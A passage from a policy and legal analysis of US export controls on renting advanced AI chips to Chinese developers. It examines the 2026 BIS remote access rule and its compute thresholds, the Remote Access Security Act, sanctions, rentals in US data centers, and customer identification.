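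A critic could reply that the end use has not changed, because the operator was already renting out computing power. The chips may not have a new end user either. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and the developer in Shanghai uses the chips but never receives them. If a new customer is enough to make a transfer, an ordinary cloud provider makes thousands of transfers a day. BIS avoids that result by regulating only large amounts of computing power for certain customers, but those limits come from its own rule, not the statute.

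WilmerHale suggests that BIS now appears to be regulating a service provided by non-US persons, which BIS said in 2009 the EAR did not do. Legal 500 says that BIS has narrowed the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. Legal 500's description seems right for sales of new chips. It is less convincing when a foreign operator simply takes on another customer, because the license requirement is then almost impossible to separate from the service.

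The transfer theory is especially hard to apply to data centers that were already serving large Chinese customers when the rule came out. If the operator carries on as before, there is no change of use to treat as a transfer. BIS has told these operators to get a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that BIS does not specifically identify the prohibition that such a license would lift. BIS can probably deny an operator more chips, but that would not show that the operator's existing business is illegal.

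BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over remote access. BIS now says it already had that power, and critics ask why it then sought the bill. WilmerHale treats the lobbying as a sign that BIS thought the law had to change.

That is a fair point but not a decisive one, because an agency may want Congress to confirm a power that it has but expects people to challenge. The bill would also do more than the 2026 rule. A chip in Virginia that has never left the country has not been part of any export or transfer, so BIS needs some other authority to control a foreigner's remote use of it. BIS could consistently believe that it had power over exported chips and needed a new law for the rest. Its support for the bill is more damaging to the claim about 2023, since BIS would naturally have mentioned then that many of the rentals Congress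 was worried about were already illegal.

BIS also took the unusual step of announcing the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that officials disagreed over whether to issue it. BIS may have to defend the rule's legal theory in court after publicly attributing it to others.

### How much a court could review

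A company that objects to a federal regulation usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers. ECRA exempts BIS from that act's provisions on judicial review. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and consider comments before making a rule, which is why BIS could put the 2026 rule into effect and then accept comments until 19 January 2027.

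A company could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its statute, though the second argument rarely succeeds. The company would have a better chance if BIS tried to penalize it and it could argue in its defense that the law never covered what it did.

In such a case the company would benefit from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The decision ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. Whether taking on a new rental customer counts as an "in-country transfer" under ECRA is a question of what the statute means.

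However, it is uncertain how far *Loper Bright* would help a company challenge BIS's reading. The Court based its decision largely on the Administrative Procedure Act, including a provision from which ECRA exempts BIS. It also relied on the older principle that judges interpret the law, which a company would argue applies with or without the act. Even so, a company that sued before facing a penalty would probably need to show more than that another reading is somewhat better than BIS's.

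The 50 percent test raises a different issue because it is BIS's interpretation of its own regulation, and courts still sometimes defer to such interpretations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court limited this deference to genuinely ambiguous regulations and said courts should not defer to a new interpretation that unfairly surprises the people it affects. The Court had refused to defer on similar grounds in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), where the Labor Department's new reading of its overtime rules would have exposed drug companies to large liabilities for a practice the department had long not challenged. A supplier accused of violating section 744.23 in 2024 could make a similar argument.

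A judge may not consider any of this for a long time. A data center operator that depends on BIS for future chips has good reason not to sue the agency, and might well prefer to drop its Chinese customers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of the dispute over future rentals by passing the bill. The House version, H.R. 2683, would add remote access to the activities the government can control under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It would cover foreigners who use a controlled item from another location through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service. BIS would no longer have to argue that a customer who uses a chip remotely has received it, or that a new rental is a change of end use.

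The bill would restrict rentals only through rules that BIS would have to write, and the definition of remote access would determine how far those rules could go. A definition covering any foreigner's use of any controlled item would give BIS potential authority over a large part of the ordinary cloud business. One limited to particular countries or dangerous uses would leave most customers unaffected but give companies more to dispute. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, so the two chambers would have to agree on the wording.

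A new law would probably do little to support BIS's claim about its past authority. It would give the agency power from the date it took effect, and a company accused over a 2024 shipment might even cite the law as evidence that BIS lacked that power before.

Bills like the Remote Access Security Act often become law as part of the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its defense bill for fiscal 2027 on 22 July 2026. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate had failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's text. Press reports on 4 December named three other chip bills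 in connection with the defense bill, which makes it less likely that the final version will include the act but does not rule it out. If Congress does not pass the act, either alone or in the defense bill, before its term ends in early January 2027, the act will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

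## The 2026 license rule for data centers outside the United States

While the Remote Access Security Act awaits a Senate vote, the main US limit on renting chips abroad to Chinese developers is section 744.24 of the EAR, the central provision of the 2026 remote access rule. A supplier needs a license if it knows its hardware is going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, covered companies with access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS left some ambiguity about what counts toward that threshold.

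### Which hardware and which companies

The EAR assign codes to controlled goods. Code 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), Section 744.24 applies to both, as well as to related products that the EAR list under other codes and the associated software and technology. The section excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

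The hardware must also be subject to the EAR, which for a chip made in Taiwan usually depends on the foreign direct product rule. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces a January 2025 change that applied this rule to advanced chips going anywhere in the world. BIS kept the change when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Norway to serve a Norwegian bank is therefore under US jurisdiction from the start, even if the shipment needs no license. If a Chinese developer later rents the chip, BIS can treat that as a change in the use of an item it already controls.

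Foreign-made products are usually exempt from US export controls if US content makes up a small enough share of their value. Companies cannot use this exemption if they know that a US-origin chip inside the product is headed for a restricted data center. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision. It probably changes little for AI servers, because the chips account for so much of their value that the servers would not qualify for the exemption anyway.

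A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a Country Group D:5 country. The group has 22 members, including China, Cambodia, Lebanon and Venezuela, and US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. The Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company is covered because of its parent, and the Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker probably is too, because its own headquarters are in China.

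Jones Day describes the restricted customers more broadly than BIS does, including companies that people in the listed countries own or control. BIS says the license requirement depends only on the location of headquarters, but data centers must consider ownership and control when they check their customers. Holland & Knight thinks those checks imply a broad reading of "ultimate parent", so a Singaporean startup with a powerful Chinese shareholder can't be sure whether it is a restricted customer.

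### The threshold in chips

National Law Review converted the threshold into a number of chips, which BIS had not done. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold of 12,000,000 equals just under 758 H100s.

| Chip | TPP each | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Aggregate TPP at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 12,000,656 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 12,007,506 |
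| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 12,024,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 12,042,000 |

Nvidia also sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72. Five racks of the GB200 version, or four of the newer GB300, exceed the threshold.

These numbers are small by industry standards. The 2,304 B200s at Nscale's site in Norway total about 83 million TPP, or seven times the threshold, and the 15,000 B200s in Tencent's deal in Japan total 45 times the threshold. The 95 eight-chip servers needed to hold 758 H100s draw roughly one megawatt, whereas in May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

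TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. Renting 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, but renting 700 for five years does not. If both customers run their chips at 40 percent of peak speed, the second performs about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 200 times as many as the first. A developer could therefore do a lot of training below the threshold by renting fewer chips for longer, although its competitors would be well ahead by the time it finished.

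### Adding up sites and customers

BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which are separate sites, connected physically or digitally, that share resources and balance workloads "as a unified whole". An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold just by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings. If a Chinese developer rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Singapore and uses them as one pool, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the requirement applies.

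The rule is less clear about sites that belong to one company but work independently. Most cloud providers connect their data centers by network, and many copy data between them for safety. The definition seems to require more than a network connection, but a provider that can move jobs freely between two sites would struggle to argue that they are separate.

It is even less clear whether BIS adds together the computing power rented by separate customers. Suppose a data center in Norway rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated companies from Beijing, Shenzhen and Moscow. Each company has access to 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have 14.2 million. The data center's suppliers need a license only if BIS counts the combined total.

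BIS's wording supports either reading. In the preamble, the explanation published with the regulation, BIS refers in one place to computing power supplied to "an entity" and in others to "companies". Holland & Knight quotes the key phrase as "for an entity", while Legal 500 quotes it as "for companies". The definition of aggregate TPP does not resolve the ambiguity, because it adds up the chips in "a group" without specifying which chips belong in the group.

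The best argument for adding the customers together is the contrast with the AI Diffusion Rule, in which BIS limited shipments "to any individual ultimate consignee". BIS evidently knows how to write a limit for each customer, but the 2026 threshold has no such phrase and refers to how much a data center provides to a class of companies. WilmerHale also describes the calculation as counting the access that companies within the rule's scope receive, which suggests a single total.

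On the other hand, BIS wants to stop covered companies from training advanced models, and three unrelated companies with 300 chips each cannot use all 900 chips to train one model unless they cooperate. A company that uses the exception for recommender systems must also tell BIS the covered company's name and the aggregate TPP provided, so BIS seems to accept "aggregate TPP" as a term for what a single customer receives.

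Counting the customers together seems the slightly better reading, and it is certainly safer for a supplier. The answer matters less if the three customers are subsidiaries of the same Chinese group, because BIS is unlikely to let a group avoid the rule by signing three contracts. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies ask about aggregation in their comments on the rule, so BIS may still settle the question.

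### Resellers and models trained for someone else

The threshold covers indirect access, so a data center can't avoid it by renting through a reseller. If a Malaysian data center rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean reseller and the reseller rents them to a developer in Shanghai, the data center is providing computing power to a covered company. The license requirement still applies only if the supplier of the chips has knowledge of this.

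In the preamble, BIS goes further and treats computing power as provided "for" a covered company when an unrestricted customer uses it to train AI models for that company, takes part in such training, or provides AI models to that company. The first two cases have a clear purpose, since without them a developer in Shanghai could pay a Singaporean contractor to rent the chips and send over the finished model.

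The third case could reach much further. Suppose a French developer trains a general-purpose model on 1,000 H100s in Norway and sells copies to 50 companies, one of them in Shenzhen. Read literally, BIS's explanation would make the Norwegian data center a restricted one, because the developer has provided a model to a covered company. The explanation sets no minimum share of customers, though it would be odd if one in fifty had that effect. It is also unclear whether a developer "provides" a model when it only sells the model's answers over the internet, or when it publishes the model for anyone to download.

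The knowledge requirement limits this. A company selling servers to the Norwegian data center will often not know who buys the French developer's models, and it could not have known about a model sale that nobody had planned when the servers shipped. But a data center that later learns of the sale may have to ask whether its own use of the chips has changed.

### When the customers change later

An operator also needs a license if it starts serving covered companies above the threshold after delivery, because BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer. BIS might lose in court because of the doubts about that legal theory, but in the meantime operators have to plan as if it holds.

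A data center can exceed the threshold by renting more chips to an existing customer or by upgrading the chips that customer already rents. If a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s, they total 11.1 million TPP, and another 100 raise the total to 12.7 million. Replacing 300 H100s with 300 B300s raises the total from 4.7 million to 16.2 million.

Suppliers must tell their buyers about this. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) traces the duty to paragraph (e) of the section, which applies to shipments without a license. The notice must warn that such a change needs BIS's authorization and explain that the party making the change must obtain it and follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. The supplier must also keep a record of the notice, which will make it harder for an operator to say later that it didn't know about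 the rule.

BIS can also require a license before a supplier knows of any restricted use or diversion. Under an "is informed" provision, it can notify a company that particular items need a license because the risk of such use or diversion is unacceptable. It can give this notice by letter to a single company or by amending the EAR.

### Getting a license, or not needing one

The EAR's license exceptions, which allow exports that would otherwise need a license, do not apply under section 744.24 unless BIS says so. BIS reviews license applications case by case, without a presumption for or against approval.

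This licensing policy is more lenient than BIS's policy on selling the same chips. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), most sales of advanced chips to covered companies face a presumption of denial. BIS reviews applications to sell certain less powerful chips to China case by case. In January 2026, it put Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips in that category, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States. A Chinese company that wants Blackwell chips therefore has a better chance on paper of renting them in Malaysia than of buying them, though nobody yet knows how many licenses BIS will grant.

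The rule makes an exception for online shops and social media companies. No license is needed if the data center provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", meaning an AI tool that does nothing but rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. The tool must work from data such as users' behavior, their past purchases or the features of the items. Anyone relying on the exception must report to BIS the covered company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks they made.

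ByteDance is an obvious candidate, since TikTok depends on choosing which video to show next. But the definition excludes any system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software, and any system that incorporates a model that does. A ranking system that uses a language model to identify what a video is about could therefore be excluded, even if users never see the language model's output. A cluster that ranks videos during the day and trains a chatbot at night would not qualify either, because the customer would not be using it exclusively for recommendations.

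This exception may prove narrow for companies that want their newest technology everywhere. It is also hard to check from outside, because the same chips can do either kind of work.

### Data centers that already serve covered companies

Operators that were providing a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies before the rule's publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS says they must "obtain" a license by then, but A&O Shearman describes the period as a window for applications. The difference matters to any operator whose application is still pending on 17 February.

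BIS did not define "significant volume". WilmerHale and A&O Shearman both expect it to mean 12,000,000 TPP, the threshold for new shipments, and no other figure would make much sense.

It is harder to say which prohibition these licenses would lift, because an operator that keeps the same customer on the same chips does not seem to be transferring anything. Section 744.23 could explain the licenses for data centers where one covered company uses more than half of the computing power, but many of the operators that received the deadline do not run such data centers. The deadline may create a new prohibition, which would make BIS's theory that it is regulating transfers even harder to defend. Or there may be no prohibition on the existing service, only a warning about what BIS will do to operators that ignore the deadline.

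Even without a new prohibition, the ordinary license trigger gives BIS considerable leverage. A supplier needs a license for hardware going to a data center that "is providing or will provide" more than 12,000,000 TPP to covered companies. The test applies to the data center as a whole. Suppose an operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai developer and orders 5,000 B200s for local banks. On a literal reading, the supplier needs a license for the B200s too, because the H100s already put the data center over the threshold.

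That gives operators a reason to serve their Chinese customers from a separate site, which Morrison Foerster advises them to consider. The separation helps only if the two sites don't share workloads, because sites that share them are linked data centers.

Hardware that was on its way when the rule came out has a shorter grace period. The old rules still apply to it if it arrives within 30 days of publication, by 19 December 2026.

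On 5 December, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) listed no amendment to the rule and no new guidance for operators. The announcement of the rule was still the newest item.

### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The 2026 remote access rule's second license requirement applies regardless of who rents the chips. Anyone sending advanced AI chips or servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within one of those countries, now needs a license. BIS sees an unacceptable risk that hardware there could be diverted to someone who could not have bought it openly. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

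According to National Law Review (2026), BIS will weigh in each case the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. So a Malaysian company's chances depend partly on its government's record. Only a few license exceptions are available, including one for companies that need chips to manufacture products.

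Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need a license, but the exporter must report every such transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the final destination, the product, its code, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS should be able to use these reports to determine fairly precisely how many chips American companies are installing in the five countries, but not who logs in to use them.

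An American cloud company gets no such exemption from section 744.24. The two requirements apply independently, as these invented cases show. Any Shanghai developer in these cases rents 1,000 H100s, and the supplier knows it.

| Data center receiving the chips | Customers | License because of the country | License under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Local banks | Yes | No |
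| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Shanghai developer | Yes | Yes |
| US-owned, in Malaysia | Local banks | No, with monthly reports | No |
| US-owned, in Malaysia | Shanghai developer | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| British-owned, in Norway | Shanghai developer | No | Yes |

The first and third rows describe the same business with different owners. The Malaysian company needs US government permission to serve Malaysian banks, while its American competitor only has to ensure that its supplier files a report. BIS presumably trusts companies that it can reach directly, but the arrangement also favors American cloud providers.

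BIS has warned governments and companies that if a country tolerates evasion of the rule, the United States may restrict imports from it, require licenses for more chip exports to it, or lower its standing under the EAR. The United States may also blacklist companies that take part in the evasion.

Holland & Knight includes the United Arab Emirates among the countries with a new license requirement, but BIS names only the other five in its summary. The difference stems from a separate decision in July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE into a more trusted country group and approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a license. The change of group would have exempted the whole country from the older license requirement for advanced chips. A&O Shearman explains that the November rule names the UAE separately so that a license is still required where the July rule calls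 for one.

Holland & Knight is therefore right that some shipments to the UAE need a license, but the UAE is not in the five-member high-risk group. License applications for shipments there get a presumption of approval, which is more favorable than the case-by-case review that now applies to Singapore.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a much more ambitious system. The Biden administration issued the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in its last days in January 2025. It would have required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions based on how much the United States trusted the destination. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying.

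The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could receive unlimited chips in most cases. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance). That is about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its allocation by making certain security commitments to the United States, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

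Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception for small buyers that allowed up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each final recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could apply for a general authorization to build data centers in many countries if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

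The 2026 threshold is less than half of the old allowance, and WilmerHale call it notably low for that reason, but the two figures limit different things. The old allowance of 26,900,000 capped the hardware that one buyer could receive in a year. It reset every January, so a buyer could have accumulated more than 5,000 H100s in three years without a license. The 2026 threshold of 12,000,000 caps the computing power that covered companies can use at any one time, and it never resets.

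The new system is therefore looser for most of the world and tighter in a few places. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Polish company would have had to share its country's allocation, because Poland was not among the eighteen allies. It can now buy any number of chips if it has no covered customers. A Malaysian university could have bought 100 H100s under the old rule's small-buyer exception, but it now generally needs a license to buy even one.

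## Foreign developers on servers inside the United States

Under the 2026 remote access rule, a company needs a license to supply chips to a data center in Johor if it knows that the data center will rent 1,000 H100s to a developer in Shanghai. If the same developer rents the same number in Virginia, normally nobody needs a license from BIS, even though US authority is strongest there.

The reason is that BIS regulates exports. Section 744.24 restricts exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and National Law Review points out that the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a "foreign country". A chip in a Virginia data center has not been exported, and taking on a new customer there cannot be an in-country transfer. Most of these chips are imported from Taiwan, but BIS says in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016) that it has no jurisdiction over imports.

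If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the EAR treat the release as a "deemed export", which needs a license if sending the same material to the person's home country would need one. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the concept covers technology and source code. It does not cover hardware, so a Chinese engineer could use the chips in person in the United States without an export taking place.

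The 2026 rule might still affect some American servers indirectly. BIS refers in the preamble to data centers "wherever located", and it adds up computing power across linked sites. If a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s in Virginia and 100 in Toronto and used them as one pool, the total would be 12.7 million TPP, which is above the threshold, but only 1.6 million of it would be in Canada. It is unclear whether a company shipping more chips to the Toronto site would have to count the ones in Virginia.

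The developer can also take its finished model home, now that the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights are gone.

### Sanctions and military customers

Sanctions can cover services, so they can apply to a server rental whether or not it counts as an export. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of blocked persons, the Specially Designated Nationals list. American companies must freeze any property they hold for a person on the list and generally may not provide that person with any service, including time on a server. The same rules apply to companies that are at least half owned by blocked persons. But having headquarters in China does not make a company a blocked person, so sanctions don't stop most Chinese developers from renting.

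OFAC can also ban a type of service to a whole country. A determination on Russia, described in an OFAC FAQ, bans providing cloud-based services for certain software to anyone in Russia. It applies to services provided from the United States and to those American companies provide from abroad. Because it covers only specified software, it is not a general ban on renting chips to Russians, but it shows that the government can restrict a cloud service without finding that an export occurred. The sanctions on Iran, Cuba and North Korea are much broader, prohibiting most services to people in those countries.

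Section 744.6, which restricts what Americans may support, also applies to services run on servers inside the United States, because it depends on the provider's nationality. It restricts a rental only if the provider knows its service would help with certain weapons or with military intelligence in countries such as China, so most commercial rentals are unaffected.

### What an Entity List designation forbids

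BIS says that American companies can do business with anyone on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. A listing only creates license requirements for exporting, reexporting or transferring items subject to the EAR. BIS has long held that renting out computing power does not send the customer any such item, so a provider in Virginia can in principle rent servers to a company on the list.

In answer to a question about visitors, BIS said that an American company may sell goods to a listed company's employees or representatives while they are in the United States, unless it knows that they intend to take the goods abroad without permission. On a literal reading, a listed Chinese company could buy advanced chips and run them in Virginia if it found a willing seller.

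A listing does make renting harder. For many listed companies, BIS requires a license for every item subject to the EAR, which can include ordinary software. A provider could therefore need a license to give such a customer its own connection software or unpublished technical manuals, even if it would not need one for other customers. BIS also treats any transaction with a listed company as a red flag and advises Americans to proceed with caution. A cloud company's lawyers may well decide that serving a listed company isn't worth the trouble.

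The list also usually doesn't cover a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiaries, which can deal freely as long as they aren't acting as fronts for their parent. The Affiliates Rule would change that for most subsidiaries, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Even if the suspension ends then, the rule will only extend the existing restrictions on items to more companies and won't ban services.

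BIS can still use the Entity List to punish a developer for what it does on rented servers. In its policy statement on AI training, BIS (2025) warned that it might list foreign companies that train models capable of supporting weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if they had not violated the EAR. A developer that only rents servers might not care much about being listed, but a company like Tencent, which also buys American hardware and software for its other businesses, has more to lose.

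### The power to close accounts under Executive Order 13984

President Trump's January 2021 order on foreign hackers who rent American servers is best known for its identity checks on customers. According to the law firm Benesch, the order also lets BIS prohibit a foreign person, or someone acting for that person, from having an account with an American provider, or attach conditions to the account.

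The Commerce Department's 2024 cloud customer proposal described how these restrictions, which it called "special measures", would work. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, the Secretary of Commerce would first consult other agencies and make one of two findings. The Secretary could find that a particular foreign person has a pattern of obtaining or offering American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or that a country has a significant number of people doing so. After the second finding, the Secretary could restrict accounts for everyone located in that country. A measure would last up to 365 days unless the department published an extension.

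This power fits AI training badly because malicious cyber activity means things like hacking, and training a chatbot isn't hacking. A finding against China as a country would avoid that problem, because it would cover innocent customers as well as hackers. But it would apply to people located in China, whereas the 2026 rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore would be outside the country measure unless it was acting for someone in China. A subsidiary incorporated in Delaware would count as a US person under the proposal, so the department would have the same difficulty with it.

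The restrictions would also take effect slowly, because providers would have 180 days before they had to apply a new measure. In that time, a developer with 50,000 H100s could finish about three training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

Trump's Executive Order 13984 appears to still be in force. He revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had built on it, but seems to have left 13984 in place. Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations' Requirements* reported that in June 2025 he amended Executive Order 13694, the 2015 order that declared the underlying emergency. The amendment suggests that he wanted to keep that emergency going. There is no public sign that the Commerce Department has ever used the power Order 13984 gives it to restrict an account, and its procedure for doing so has only been proposed.

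### Who has rented in the United States

The clearest reported case is from 2024, when The Information's *China's Nvidia Loophole* reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, an American cloud company, for use inside the United States. The report relied on two people with knowledge of the arrangement. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, had sought a similar deal with other providers. Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about getting chips for data centers they would run themselves in the United States.

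DCD's *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US* reports that two smaller American cloud companies refused to rent H100s to Chinese customers because doing so seemed to go against the spirit of the chip controls. Asked for comment, Nvidia said it supported new AI data centers in the United States.

A Reuters investigation that August, carried in VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, found more customers, but it is weaker evidence about American servers because the article does not give the servers' locations. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 state-linked organizations seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services, which they reached through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an account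 with access to A100 and H100 chips. That sum would not pay for training a large model.

Tender documents can also be misleading. A vocational college in Fujian spent 85,000 yuan on an account that was supposed to give it access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. Amazon told Reuters that most of the money went to skills training and that the small part spent on cloud services involved no restricted chips.

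The largest request in the Reuters list came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 servers with eight A100s each. Those 4,000 chips come to about 20 million TPP, well above the 2026 threshold for foreign data centers. A Chinese company won the contract in April 2024, but Reuters could not identify the cloud provider. BIS put the university on the Entity List the following month, partly over quantum technology that could help China's military. If the servers were in the United States, the listing alone would not have made the rental illegal, though section 744.6 might have applied because of the university's military links.

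There is little evidence of large Chinese rentals in the United States since then. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, used Epoch AI's data on overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. About 94 percent of the computing power was at three sites in Johor, and most of the rest was at an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia. That suggests Chinese developers mostly chose Southeast Asia while it was open to them. But a Chinese customer using part of a big American cloud would be much harder to spot than one filling a building in Johor.

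Foreign developers may now look to the United States, and ChinaTalk asks whether they will start renting computing power there in large numbers. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* doubts that the big American providers would take the risk, especially for Chinese companies that compete with them directly. In early November, Oracle dropped a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. ChinaTalk mentions the lease alongside the Batam site in Indonesia, so the chips may not have been in the United States, but the same pressure would presumably work at least as well on a lease inside the country.

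US cloud providers do not refuse all Chinese customers. Two former Amazon executives told Reuters in 2024 that the company had sales teams for Chinese clients at home and abroad, and Amazon said it complied with US law. A provider that turns down a request from Tencent for 100,000 chips might still rent a few hundred to a less famous company. It could also become less cautious if the US government paid less attention to the issue.

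### Whether to close the gap

One argument for letting foreign developers use servers inside the United States is that the US government can find out more about a training run in Virginia than about one in Johor, Malaysia. It can demand a provider's records through an American court and send investigators to the building without asking another government. It might learn which Chinese companies are training large models, when they are doing so and how many chips they are using.

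People who want to end this access can answer that the government learns about foreign training runs only if it asks, because American providers have no general duty to report them. Even a cooperative provider may know only the size of the cluster and the name on the contract. Supporters of access could reply that Washington should then require reports, since the government would learn more from a Chinese developer that must accept reporting in return for access than from one it has turned away.

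The United States can also cut off a customer more easily when the servers are on American soil. If Treasury blocks a developer, an American provider has to stop serving it at once, whereas BIS can mostly threaten a Malaysian operator with the loss of future chips. However, if a developer has already copied a finished model to Shanghai, it keeps the model after its account is cut off. The threat is more effective against a company that needs American servers every day to run its models for users, or one that is halfway through a long training run, provided that someone notices the run in time.

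Renting chips to foreign developers also brings American cloud companies revenue. One of them would presumably have wanted the $1.2 billion contract that Tencent signed with a Japanese provider. Critics can reply that if chips are scarce, renting them to Tencent leaves fewer for American developers.

The argument for closing the gap is that a model trained in Virginia is just as useful to the Chinese military as one trained on the same chips in Johor. Dave McCormick, a Republican senator who sponsors the Remote Access Security Act, complained that "bad actors" could train models on chips under US jurisdiction and that BIS had no authority to require a license, according to Latham & Watkins. BIS now claims that authority over many chips abroad, but his complaint still holds for chips inside the United States.

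This argument was weaker before November 2026, because Chinese developers refused by American providers would have gone to Johor and rented the same chips where the US government could see less. Large rentals in Johor now require a license too, so closing the American route would leave these developers with fewer places to go. Those who favor keeping it open can still warn that some would turn to smuggled chips or to many small rentals below the threshold, which are harder to monitor. But a developer that wants tens of thousands of chips in one place can't easily get them that way.

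The gap also makes the rule harder to defend abroad. A Malaysian operator now risks losing its chip supply if it serves a customer whom an American competitor can serve from a data center in Virginia without a license. The operator might naturally suspect that the US government wants the business to go to American companies.

For large training runs, the case for closing the gap, or at least attaching strict conditions, seems stronger than the case for leaving it open. The benefits of keeping Chinese developers on American servers depend on reporting duties that don't exist yet, and BIS's reasons for restricting their use of servers in Johor apply equally to servers in Virginia. Small rentals are different because BIS doesn't restrict most of them abroad either.

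ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify that the restrictions cover US data centers. BIS probably can't do that just by rewording section 744.24, but Congress could give it the authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The president could act sooner under IEEPA by declaring an emergency that covers foreign AI training and restricting cloud services directly, much as Treasury restricted cloud software for Russia.

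## Identifying the customers of a cloud provider

In 2009, BIS told cloud providers that they had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. The Commerce Department's 2024 cloud customer proposal would have made American providers identify their foreign customers, whatever chips those customers used. Under the 2026 remote access rule, if a foreign data center won't tell its chip supplier enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows the chips are going to a restricted use.

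People call both approaches "know your customer", or KYC, a phrase from banking that covers several quite different checks.

### Who, whose, where and what

A provider can ask who a customer is, who owns it, where it is based and what it is doing. The answer to one question may not answer the others. For example, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a Singaporean company, rented B200 chips from Nscale in Norway. An extract from Singapore's company register would prove that Spring exists, but it might not show that ByteDance ultimately owns it. To find that out, a provider may have to get Spring's list of shareholders, then the list for each company named there, and so on up the chain of ownership.

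Where a company is based can mean where it is incorporated, where its managers run it, or where its engineers log in. A Shanghai developer can set up a subsidiary in Singapore and send its engineers to work in Kuala Lumpur while keeping its headquarters in Shanghai. An internet address shows only where a connection appears to come from, and cheap software can disguise its real origin.

None of this paperwork shows what the customer is doing. The company documents would look the same whether Spring's chips were ranking videos or training a chatbot.

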